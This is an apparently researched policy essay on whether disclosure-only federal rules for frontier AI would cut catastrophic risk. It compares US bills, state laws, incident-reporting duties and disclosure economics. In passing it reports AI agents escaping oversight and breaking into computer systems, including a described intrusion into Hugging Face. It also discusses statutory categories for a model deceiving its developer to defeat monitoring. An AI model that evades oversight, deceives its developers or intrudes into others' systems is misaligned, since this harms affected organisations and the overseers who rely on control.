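# Would Disclosure-Only Federal Rules for Frontier AI Reduce Catastrophic Risk?

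## The proposed exchange of state authority for federal disclosure

Disclosure-only regulation of frontier AI requires the companies behind the most advanced AI models to publish how they handle the worst dangers and to report serious incidents to the government, but does not set a safety standard they must meet. Proposals in the U.S. Congress have combined federal requirements of this kind with a ban on state regulation of how companies develop such models. Supporters want one national rule instead of many. Opponents think the states would give up real authority in exchange for documents that commit a developer to little. California, New York and Illinois already have disclosure laws, but Congress has not yet passed a safety statute for frontier models.

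### What the laws cover

The main US laws and bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as a company that trains one. Large developers have extra duties. The federal draft of June 2026 defined "large" as having more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), compares that draft with the state laws and finds the definitions largely the same.

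The bill text that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) posted in July defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, the first of which is helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because the definition includes storage and use, it covers a model that a company keeps in-house and never sells. It excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents. The June draft had omitted the words "single incident", which FPF noted was a departure from state law, and the July bill restored them.

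The proposal would require three disclosures. First, large developers would publish a safety framework explaining how they decide that a model has become dangerous, what they then do about it, how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model), and how they govern their own internal use. Under the June draft, they would review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. Second, a model report would accompany each new or substantially changed model and cover its intended uses, its restrictions, the developer's risk assessments and any part that outsiders played in them. Third, developers would report incidents to the government. The June draft gave them 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

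None of the three sets how safe a model must be. The developer picks its own thresholds, and the law at most requires it to follow what it wrote. An independent audit goes further, since someone outside the company checks whether its claims are true and whether its practices match them. A substantive safety duty goes further still and requires the developer to reach a level of safety, or else not to train, use or release the model.

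Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen, and to hold back any model that scores above some threshold. Under a disclosure-only rule, the public can read the promise and, later, the company's reported result. With an audit, an outsider sees the test records and can object that the test was too easy or that staff stopped it early. Under a substantive duty, a regulator sets the threshold, and releasing a model that exceeds it is illegal.

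The other half of the exchange is preemption. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can specify how far the override goes. The same disclosure duties can be set as either a floor or a ceiling. Every developer must meet a federal floor, but states may require more. A ceiling prevents states from requiring more and makes their existing stricter laws unenforceable.

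### From the moratorium to the bills of December 2026

The first preemption proposal Congress considered had no safety rules attached. It was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, part of a large budget bill in 2025. Negotiators shortened it to five years in search of a compromise, but in July the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it from the bill. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so President Trump's order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt them.

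The states kept legislating in the meantime. By October 2026, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models. (AEI is the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington.)

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to sign on to a bill that would preempt state laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos as her reason for taking part. On 4 June 2026 the two released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the draft as a request for feedback before formal introduction.

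For three years, the draft's preemption clause would have stopped states from passing, keeping or enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. It would not have blocked laws on the use and deployment of AI. Development and deployment are hard to separate in practice. FPF observed that a state could probably keep a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public, but that a law requiring changes to a model's training or testing before release would be in doubt. The clause would clearly have blocked the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" these laws and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version, but Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans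 for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned the existing floor "into a federal ceiling".

Seven weeks later the sponsors cut the draft down to its frontier provisions. They introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They narrowed the preemption and tightened the auditing, but their stated aim was still a uniform national standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations" (announcement reproduced by Capitol Releases). ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption of state safeguards and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

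By November preemption had lost support. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The same day Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Draft text followed on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. That week Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, put forward the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three bills and reported that none of them preempts stronger state laws, which it called "a remarkable shift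 in what's politically acceptable".

The table shows how the terms changed, based on FPF's account for June, the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) for July, and Hashim and colleagues' account for the later texts.

| Proposal | Outside checks | Government power over safety | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Licensed auditors, every six months | Fines for violations; auditors, not the government, judge whether safeguards are adequate | Three-year bar on laws that specifically regulate model development |
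| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed auditors | Minimum requirements for safety frameworks; emergency orders | Preemption, narrower than in June |
| FRONTIER Act, revised, November 2026 | Independent verifiers | Power to block dangerous models; no binding safety standards | Stronger state laws stand |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Independent verifiers | Approval required before release | Stronger state laws stand |
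| SAFE AI Act, draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards; power to block release; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Stronger state laws stand |

### Why disclosure alone is still a live question

The leading federal bills now go beyond disclosure, and the Obernolte–Trahan texts required audits from the start. The December bills also do not require states to give up stronger laws. Disclosure alone still deserves a separate assessment because negotiators can agree on it most easily, which makes it the part most likely to survive if they drop the other provisions.

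Disclosure already has broad support. Three states have enacted the three disclosures, and the federal draft copied them closely. Audits are more contested. When the June draft appeared, the tech industry group NetChoice supported the effort in general but complained to Roll Call of an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets. Binding standards have less support still, and even the revised FRONTIER Act omits them.

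The vote count supports the same conclusion. Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but a bill will still need either the signature of a president who has asked for preemption or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The three bills have one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act. Obernolte is not a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan has said that the two are still talking. If Republicans want concessions in exchange for their support, obvious candidates are restoring some preemption and dropping whatever developers like least.

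Proposed terms can also get weaker. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. Anthropic responded to the criticism by saying it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

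This forecast about bargaining could prove wrong. Bills have become stronger since June, and the executive branch has gone beyond disclosure without waiting for Congress. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* described the administration in August as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", and the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Even a strong statute would take time to work. The SAFE AI Act would make emergency powers to halt a model available almost at once, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after passage. Until then, the states' disclosure duties would remain the main statutory rules in force.

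### The case for disclosure and the case against relying on it

People who favour disclosure begin with how little lawmakers know. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements of the July bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, says the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. A safety standard that Congress wrote today might test for the wrong thing in a year. Published frameworks and reports would show legislators what good practice looks like before they make any of it mandatory, and would give courts a written record of what a developer knew and promised. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for building infrastructure "so that Congress, courts, and the American people can stay informed" without micromanaging how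 companies develop models. His colleague Daniel King also welcomed a bill that did not write detailed technical standards into law. Both were praising disclosure together with independent verification. A defender of disclosure alone can use their argument about flexibility, but has to explain why the information would be reliable when nobody outside the company checks it.

The fullest statement of the opposing case is a letter of 16 September 2026 to the leaders and members of the Senate, which ARI (2026) published. It was signed by twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, and by five individuals, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman. The signatories pointed to that summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped human oversight and broke into computer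 systems, and said that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" unless Congress pairs it with binding federal standards. They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent evaluation of models before both internal and external deployment, and a federal minimum that states are free to add to. They also said that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

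The signatories criticised voluntary transparency. A statute with fines of up to $1 million a day, as in the June draft, would make it harder for a company to stay silent, so their evidence of concealment is a weaker argument against compulsory disclosure than against voluntary promises. Their other point applies to compulsory disclosure too, because a developer can truthfully report that its model is dangerous, release it, and still comply fully with a disclosure-only rule. For that reason, ARI has asked for a defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases.

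The two camps disagree less than the letter suggests. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft and later endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a release that Capitol Releases reproduced, and then signed the September letter. Encode AI also signed, after its general counsel had called the July bill a step in the right direction. Nearly everyone quoted here wants outside checks. They disagree about whether anyone can write sound safety standards yet and whether states should have to give up authority in the meantime.

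### Added effect as the standard of judgement

A federal disclosure law could be useful and still not justify giving up state authority. Its benefit should be measured against the duties developers already have. When a company posts a safety framework on its website to comply with California law, federal officials can read it too, so a federal law requiring the same document would give them little new information. The added benefit would have to come from something else, such as a federal office with the expertise to act on incident reports, or nationwide duties that a court challenge to one state's law cannot undo.

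Preempting state law would reduce the net benefit of federal disclosure rules. Illinois requires independent audits of large developers. New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while the June draft allowed 15 days in most cases. State definitions of a reportable incident also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which the June draft's definition did not. A disclosure-only federal law that preempted state rules would remove the audits and could loosen the other requirements. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the July bill, asked that states keep their laws until the federal replacements are ready, since there could otherwise be a period with neither in force.

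The net reduction in catastrophic risk from a federal disclosure law is the risk it would remove beyond what state laws remove now, minus both the protection lost when existing state duties lapse and the protection states would have added later. If the federal law is a floor that states can exceed, neither loss occurs, and even a weak disclosure law probably does some good. If it is a ceiling that states cannot exceed, it could increase risk overall, depending on how much publication changes what developers and officials do and on what the states would otherwise have enacted.

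## What the laws require and what they leave out

Of the three state laws on frontier AI, only California's is in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some Illinois duties, including the audit, do not begin until 2028. California's law, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the template for the other two and for the federal texts of June and July.

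### California's duties one by one

California's cutoff for large developers is $500 million in yearly revenue, the same as in the June draft. Each large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, internal use, outside assessors, incident response and the events that would prompt an update. Because the law requires only a description of the company's approach, the company does not have to hire an outside assessor and can word its thresholds as loosely as it likes.

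A model report is due before or at the moment of release. Release means making the model available to a third party for use, so a model that stays in-house needs no report. For a frontier developer below the revenue threshold, the report has seven entries, none of which concerns danger: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outsiders took part and the other steps they took under the framework. The statute encourages developers to match industry best practice but doesn't require it, and Illinois's law does the same, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

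Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

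Many serious-sounding events fall outside this list. If a foreign government stole a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into other companies' computers, the developer would have to report it only if the event injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or involved deception of the kind described. That test is hard to meet for events such as the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

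A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The 15-day report briefly describes the incident and states its date, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. These reports are exempt from state public-records law, so outsiders will see only an anonymised, combined yearly summary. The office also receives confidential summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

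Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require them to send the full text to the state. The FRONTIER Act would have required developers to give the Commerce Department an unredacted copy, so officials could check whether text redacted as a trade secret was in fact an embarrassing test result.

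The ban on false statements is one of the stronger parts of SB 53. A frontier developer may not materially mislead anyone about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it handles that risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but it covers statements outside official filings, such as those in a blog post or an interview. The matching clauses in the two federal texts cover only knowing falsehoods in model reports. The FRONTIER Act has separate penalties for false information in a large developer's registration with the Commerce Department, and for material misstatements or omissions in the reports that the largest developers file after an outside assessment.

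A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state attorney general can sue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have duties too, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

### The duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53 also requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes, and failing to do so is itself a violation. This takes the law slightly beyond disclosure, because the state can enforce standards that the company chose. Suppose a company writes in its framework that it will not release any model that scores above 50 percent on a test of how well it helps users make pathogens. If it then releases a model that scores 60 percent, the attorney general can seek a penalty for the release, even if the company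 reported the score honestly.

The company can also change the standard. If it raises the limit to 70 percent, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or the justification, and the statute doesn't forbid a weaker framework. The 30 days appear to run from the change, so a company could raise its limit, release the model, and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change. Leaving the old framework on its website in the meantime might count as misleading, which would give the company a reason to publish sooner. The duty therefore works best against carelessness and quiet backsliding. A company that openly decides to take more risk faces some publicity and a written record that a court could later read.

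A developer can avoid even this much by promising nothing specific, since it can be penalized for breaking a numerical limit but is very unlikely to violate a sentence about "appropriate safeguards". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Bullock, who writes for LawAI, says xAI complies with SB 53 through a "barebones framework" that describes its practices in cursory and general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand the detail its competitors provide. This is Bullock's legal judgement and not a court's ruling, but it fits the text of the law, which lists topics and sets no standard for how well a developer must treat them.

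California's legislators chose this design. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described "a very light-touch approach" and called the bill much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed. The final version also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general make rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Bullock thinks the light touch was right for a state law, but also that it leads to thin documents.

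### How the other texts differ

The table compares the duties on large developers. The New York column follows the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). The federal columns follow the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* and the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as introduced in July. The Illinois entries rely on Bullock; *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026); and *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026).

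| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum quality of documents | None beyond the list of topics | Framework must describe practices "in detail" | Closely follows California | Commerce Department may set it | Commerce must set it for frameworks |
| Rulemaking power | None over document quality | Broad (Department of Financial Services) | None explicit | Broad (Commerce), for three years | Commerce, on frameworks, auditors and reporting procedures |
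| Audits | None | None | Yearly, on compliance, from 2028 | Every six months, on compliance and adequacy | Yearly on compliance; for the largest developers, also on adequacy at least every six months |
| Incident clock | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Internal deployment | In the framework; confidential summaries, on the developer's own schedule if it prefers | In the framework; confidential summaries, on a schedule the state accepts | In the framework; regular summaries to the state | In the framework; a confidential channel with no set schedule | Confidential summaries; audits and emergency orders also reach it |
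| Power to order changes or stop a model | None | None on safety grounds | None | No clear power; auditors recommend changes | Emergency orders |

All five shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens death or serious injury. Otherwise, California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they have facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A developer therefore cannot extend New York's deadline by delaying a formal finding.

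Among the states, New York comes closest to setting a standard of quality. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, and the amended law gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement authority (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could match the Commerce Department in regulating software companies based in California. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

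Illinois's law closely follows California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but adds an audit requirement. The auditor checks compliance, which for the framework means whether the company did what it wrote, so a thin framework leaves little to check. Bullock also worries that the company chooses and pays the auditor, under a statute that requires only "demonstrated competence" and accepted practice, with no regulator to define either. The experimental evidence bears on whether audits work under these conditions.

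The June draft would have let Commerce set the "minimum quality" of frameworks and reports, as well as the thresholds and methods for managing catastrophic risk. Commerce could have used this power to turn a disclosure law into something close to a safety standard without another vote in Congress. But it would not have been required to use the power, and both the power and the disclosure duties would have expired three years after enactment. Developers would have had a year to publish their first frameworks, so those frameworks would have been binding for about two years.

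Its auditors would have judged adequacy as well as compliance. The test was whether a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. It had no numerical threshold, so a model with very large expected benefits could have passed despite a large risk. It is unclear what would have followed a failing grade. Bullock points out that a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to act on the recommendations. Another clause would have stopped any government from regulating companies with information they gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office running the scheme. This fits poorly with the office's power to refer audit findings for enforcement, and a company's lawyers would probably have exploited the conflict.

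The July text settled more of these questions. It gave Commerce 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and dropped the three-year expiry. It redefined a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, which includes heavily funded companies that still have low sales. The reviews of adequacy apply only to "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These companies must respond to each review in writing, and the auditor then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. However, no clause clearly requires a company to make the recommended changes.

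Unlike every earlier version, the July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, while a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill defines "imminent" loosely, as "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm, so on a literal reading the Secretary could act well before any harm was near.

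In return, the July text would have made this procedure, with its deadlines and court review, the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration has already improvised other ways. According to Bullock, in June 2026 it used export controls that in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. A disclosure-only law would leave such improvised methods available and create no procedure for restricting a model.

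A provision in the California and New York laws weakens the argument that federal disclosure rules must preempt state law to spare companies duplicate paperwork. Officials in both states can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least equivalent to their own, and developers can then comply by following the federal rule, though they would still have to send New York copies. A federal rule with a 72-hour deadline could qualify in both states without displacing any state law. The 15-day deadline in the June draft could not have qualified in New York.

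### A vague framework and a dangerous model

Suppose a large developer's framework covers every required topic in general terms. The company writes that it tests its models for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards in proportion to the results, and has senior staff review the results before release. It doesn't say which scores would require a response or what that response would be. Tests then show that a new model can give a novice expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The senior staff review the result, decide that a light filter on the model's answers is enough, and release the model with a report that accurately describes the finding.

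In California the company has probably broken no rule. It published a framework on the required topics and followed it: it ran the tests, applied the safeguard and held the review. Its report summarises the assessment and the result, and nobody made a false statement. Discovering a dangerous ability in a test is not a critical safety incident, so the company had nothing to report to the Office of Emergency Services. The answer would change if the company had left the finding out of its report, or if the model had exceeded a limit in the company's framework. Even then, the company could have rewritten the limit first.

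New York's attorney general would have a better argument, because a framework this general may not describe anything "in detail", and state rules could make the requirement more exact. But the violation would be only in how the company described its practices, so it could pay the fine, describe the same practices at greater length and keep the model on the market. From 2028, Illinois would send in an auditor, who could confirm that the company had done what it promised.

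Under the June draft, the outcome would depend on what rules the Commerce Department had issued. If it had issued rules on minimum quality, the framework would probably violate them. If it had also set thresholds or methods for managing risk, the release might violate those too. If it had issued nothing, the company would face only a licensed auditor's finding that its safeguards were inadequate, which it might be free to ignore.

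Under the July text, the framework would probably fail the mandatory minimum requirements. The release would still be lawful when it happened, because the bill required no prior approval. If the company was very large and its auditor saw an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the model withdrawn, and keeping it available would be illegal only after that order.

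An employee who thought the release was reckless would also have different protection under each text. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. According to Bullock, the June draft protected only reports of violations of federal law. In this example, there may be no such violation to report. The July text has no whistleblower section.

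### Models below the computing line

All the duties described so far apply only to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had used fewer operations than this to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold therefore misses some models that the laws were meant to cover.

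The effect depends on whether a duty applies to the developer or to the model. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the line, and the statute sets no point at which it stops being one. "Most" suggests that some Claude models crossed the line, so Anthropic presumably remains a frontier developer. It must keep a framework, review it yearly and tell the truth about following it. But the framework, model reports, incident reports and summaries of internal use have to cover only frontier models. For a model below the line, California encourages incident reports but doesn't require them, and a system card is voluntary however capable the model is.

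Two parts of SB 53 may cover more models. The whistleblower provisions apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, the broader class of general-purpose models, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. If a company writes its framework to cover every model it releases, the duty to follow the framework arguably extends to all of them too, though the company can narrow the framework at its next revision.

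Developers must add the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations at first and 3 × 10^25 afterwards totals 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered. The definition does not mention computing used to train a larger model whose outputs are then used to train a smaller one. On a plain reading, a developer could train a very large model, use its outputs to train a smaller one, and release only the smaller one, without a model report. The July bill addressed this problem only for emergency orders. An order against a frontier model would also bind any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, whatever its size.

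None of the texts makes the thresholds easy to lower. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting in January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The June draft similarly provided for yearly recommendations to Congress. The July FRONTIER Act let officials change the computing, revenue and spending thresholds themselves, but only by raising them. Raising the computing threshold makes sense when computers get cheaper, because small companies with unremarkable models would otherwise cross it. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. If developers learn to reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing, a model that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 and is no longer covered. The bill required officials to take such advances into account but didn't let them lower the threshold in response.

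The July preemption clause would have made this gap harder to fill. The federal disclosure duties covered only frontier models, but the clause barred states from imposing new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting obligations concerning catastrophic risk from any AI model. A state could not have required model reports for capable systems below 10^26 operations, even though no federal rule required them. The November revision leaves stronger state laws in place, so the problem would return only if Congress restored the July terms.

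## How publication could change a developer's behaviour in theory

A disclosure-only law doesn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, so it can reduce catastrophic risk only if people act on the information or the developer changes its behaviour because it expects them to.

### From a published fact to a safer decision

For publication to change a developer's behaviour, five things have to happen. The developer learns something about its model, for instance that the model can help a novice make a pathogen. It reports the finding truthfully. Someone reads the report and understands it. That person can hurt the company, perhaps by cancelling a contract, suing, or passing a law. And the company expects to lose more from that than from changing course, so it delays the release or adds safeguards.

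All five steps must happen, so their chances multiply. If each one happened four times in five, given the ones before it, all five would happen about a third of the time. If the third step happened only one time in ten, because hardly anyone who could penalise the developer understood the report, all five would happen about 4 percent of the time. Better reporting rules would then achieve very little, because the main obstacle would be the readers' lack of understanding.

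*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, describes the later steps as an "action cycle". A company publishes what the law requires, users of the information change their behaviour, and the company notices and responds. In Los Angeles County, restaurants must post a hygiene grade in the window. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat, know what a C means, and can go somewhere else, and the owner can see the empty tables. A frontier model report looks more like the safety data sheets that US employers must provide for hazardous chemicals, where the cycle is much weaker. One study found that workers understood only about 60 percent of the sheets, and many workers could neither change jobs easily nor persuade managers to use other chemicals.

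Fung and his co-authors also distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. If nutrition labels lead shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have had an effect without improving heart health. Publication could similarly have an effect without being effective if an AI company responded to bad publicity about a test result by dropping the test.

A disclosure law can change a company's behaviour before anyone reads the disclosure. A managing director who expects a bad headline may fix the problem first, and preparing the disclosure can itself prompt changes. When a US law made chief executives sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution, some said it was the first time they had focused on the total. Staff who have to write a safety framework may likewise discover that nobody has decided what to do about a bad test result. The effect of preparing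 a disclosure is probably the law's most dependable benefit, because it doesn't require an outside reader. But it is largest the first time, and a federal law that asked for the framework California already requires would mostly repeat the exercise.

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) contrasts disclosure with ordinary standards. A standard specifies whether, when and sometimes how a company must change. Disclosure gives the company an "ambiguous signal" and lets it decide how to respond. That flexibility helps when the right answer varies from place to place, as when a town weighs pollution against jobs. The 2007 book lists conditions under which disclosure works best, and three of them fit frontier AI poorly: people agree on how to measure improvement, users are able to make better choices, and it is acceptable for some people to end up safer than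 others. Congress, for example, banned leaded petrol rather than labelling it and letting drivers decide, because labels would have left children in some communities exposed to more lead than children in others.

Catastrophic risk fails the last condition even more clearly than lead did. A hospital that refuses to buy from a reckless developer is still exposed to a pathogen that somebody else made with that developer's model. The buyer of a risky model also gets all of its usefulness but bears a tiny share of the possible harm, so the buyer might understand the report perfectly and buy anyway. Fung and colleagues similarly argue that greenhouse gases are a problem of overusing a shared resource more than of missing information, and they think tradable permits fit that problem better than disclosure. Most of the pressure on AI developers therefore has to come from people who act for the public,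 such as officials, judges and legislators, and it depends on their powers and on whether they read the documents.

### Why safe developers might publish anyway

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that sellers with private information may reveal all of it voluntarily, because buyers will draw conclusions from silence. This effect, which economists call unraveling, is one argument that disclosure rules are barely needed.

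In a simple example, four developers have models with true safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Readers know the four scores but not which developer has which, and each developer wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible. If all four stay silent, readers can only assume the average, 60, for each model. The developers with 90 and 70 therefore do better by publishing. Readers then know that the two silent developers have 50 and 30, and assume 40 for each. So the developer with 50 publishes as well, and readers can infer that the last developer's score is 30, even though nobody has required it to publish.

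The result needs several conditions, and safety claims about frontier models strain nearly all of them.

According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, unraveling depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is a law of this kind. But outsiders usually can't repeat a test on an unreleased model, or on a version without its safeguards. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean that the model is safe or that the testers gave up early, so even an accurately reported score can mislead readers. If the 30-point developer can publish something that looks like a 70, readers can't use publication to identify the developer that is really a 70.

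Readers must also know that the company has the information. Suppose there are eight developers, two with each score, and that one of each pair has tested its model, while the other has not and so has nothing to publish. If the tested developers with scores of 50 and 30 keep quiet, readers see six silent companies, made up of the four untested ones, whose scores average 60, and the two hiding a result. The average for all six is about 53. That is higher than either hidden score, so both developers keep their results to themselves and the unraveling stops halfway. They can plausibly say "we haven't tested for that" because it is true of some companies.

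The theory requires that disclosure do little harm. Detailed accounts of how a model helped a tester with a pathogen could help a criminal, and details of its training could help a rival. A careful developer therefore has legitimate reasons to leave things out, and a careless one can give the same reasons. The theory also requires readers to agree about what counts as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises the argument that a company may prefer silence when it is unsure what its audience wants. For example, a high score for finding flaws in software could win a developer security customers but alarm a regulator.

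Finally, readers have to be suspicious enough to treat silence as bad news, and laboratory experiments can test whether they are. They also have to be suspicious of vague documents. Once a law requires every company to publish a framework, no large developer can be completely silent, but it can reveal almost as little by writing a few general sentences about "appropriate safeguards". A sceptical reader should assume that a company with strict limits would have stated them.

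A legal duty to publish stops a company from withholding a bad result simply because publication would hurt it, but it can also discourage testing. In the example with eight developers, a company that tests voluntarily can publish a score of 90 or 70 and hide a 50 or 30, so testing raises its expected reputation from about 53 to about 67. If it must publish every result, and readers treat companies known not to have tested as average, its expected reputation is 60 whether or not it tests. It then has no reputational reason to pay for a test. California lets developers choose their tests, so a company can comply while avoiding the tests whose results it would least like to publish.

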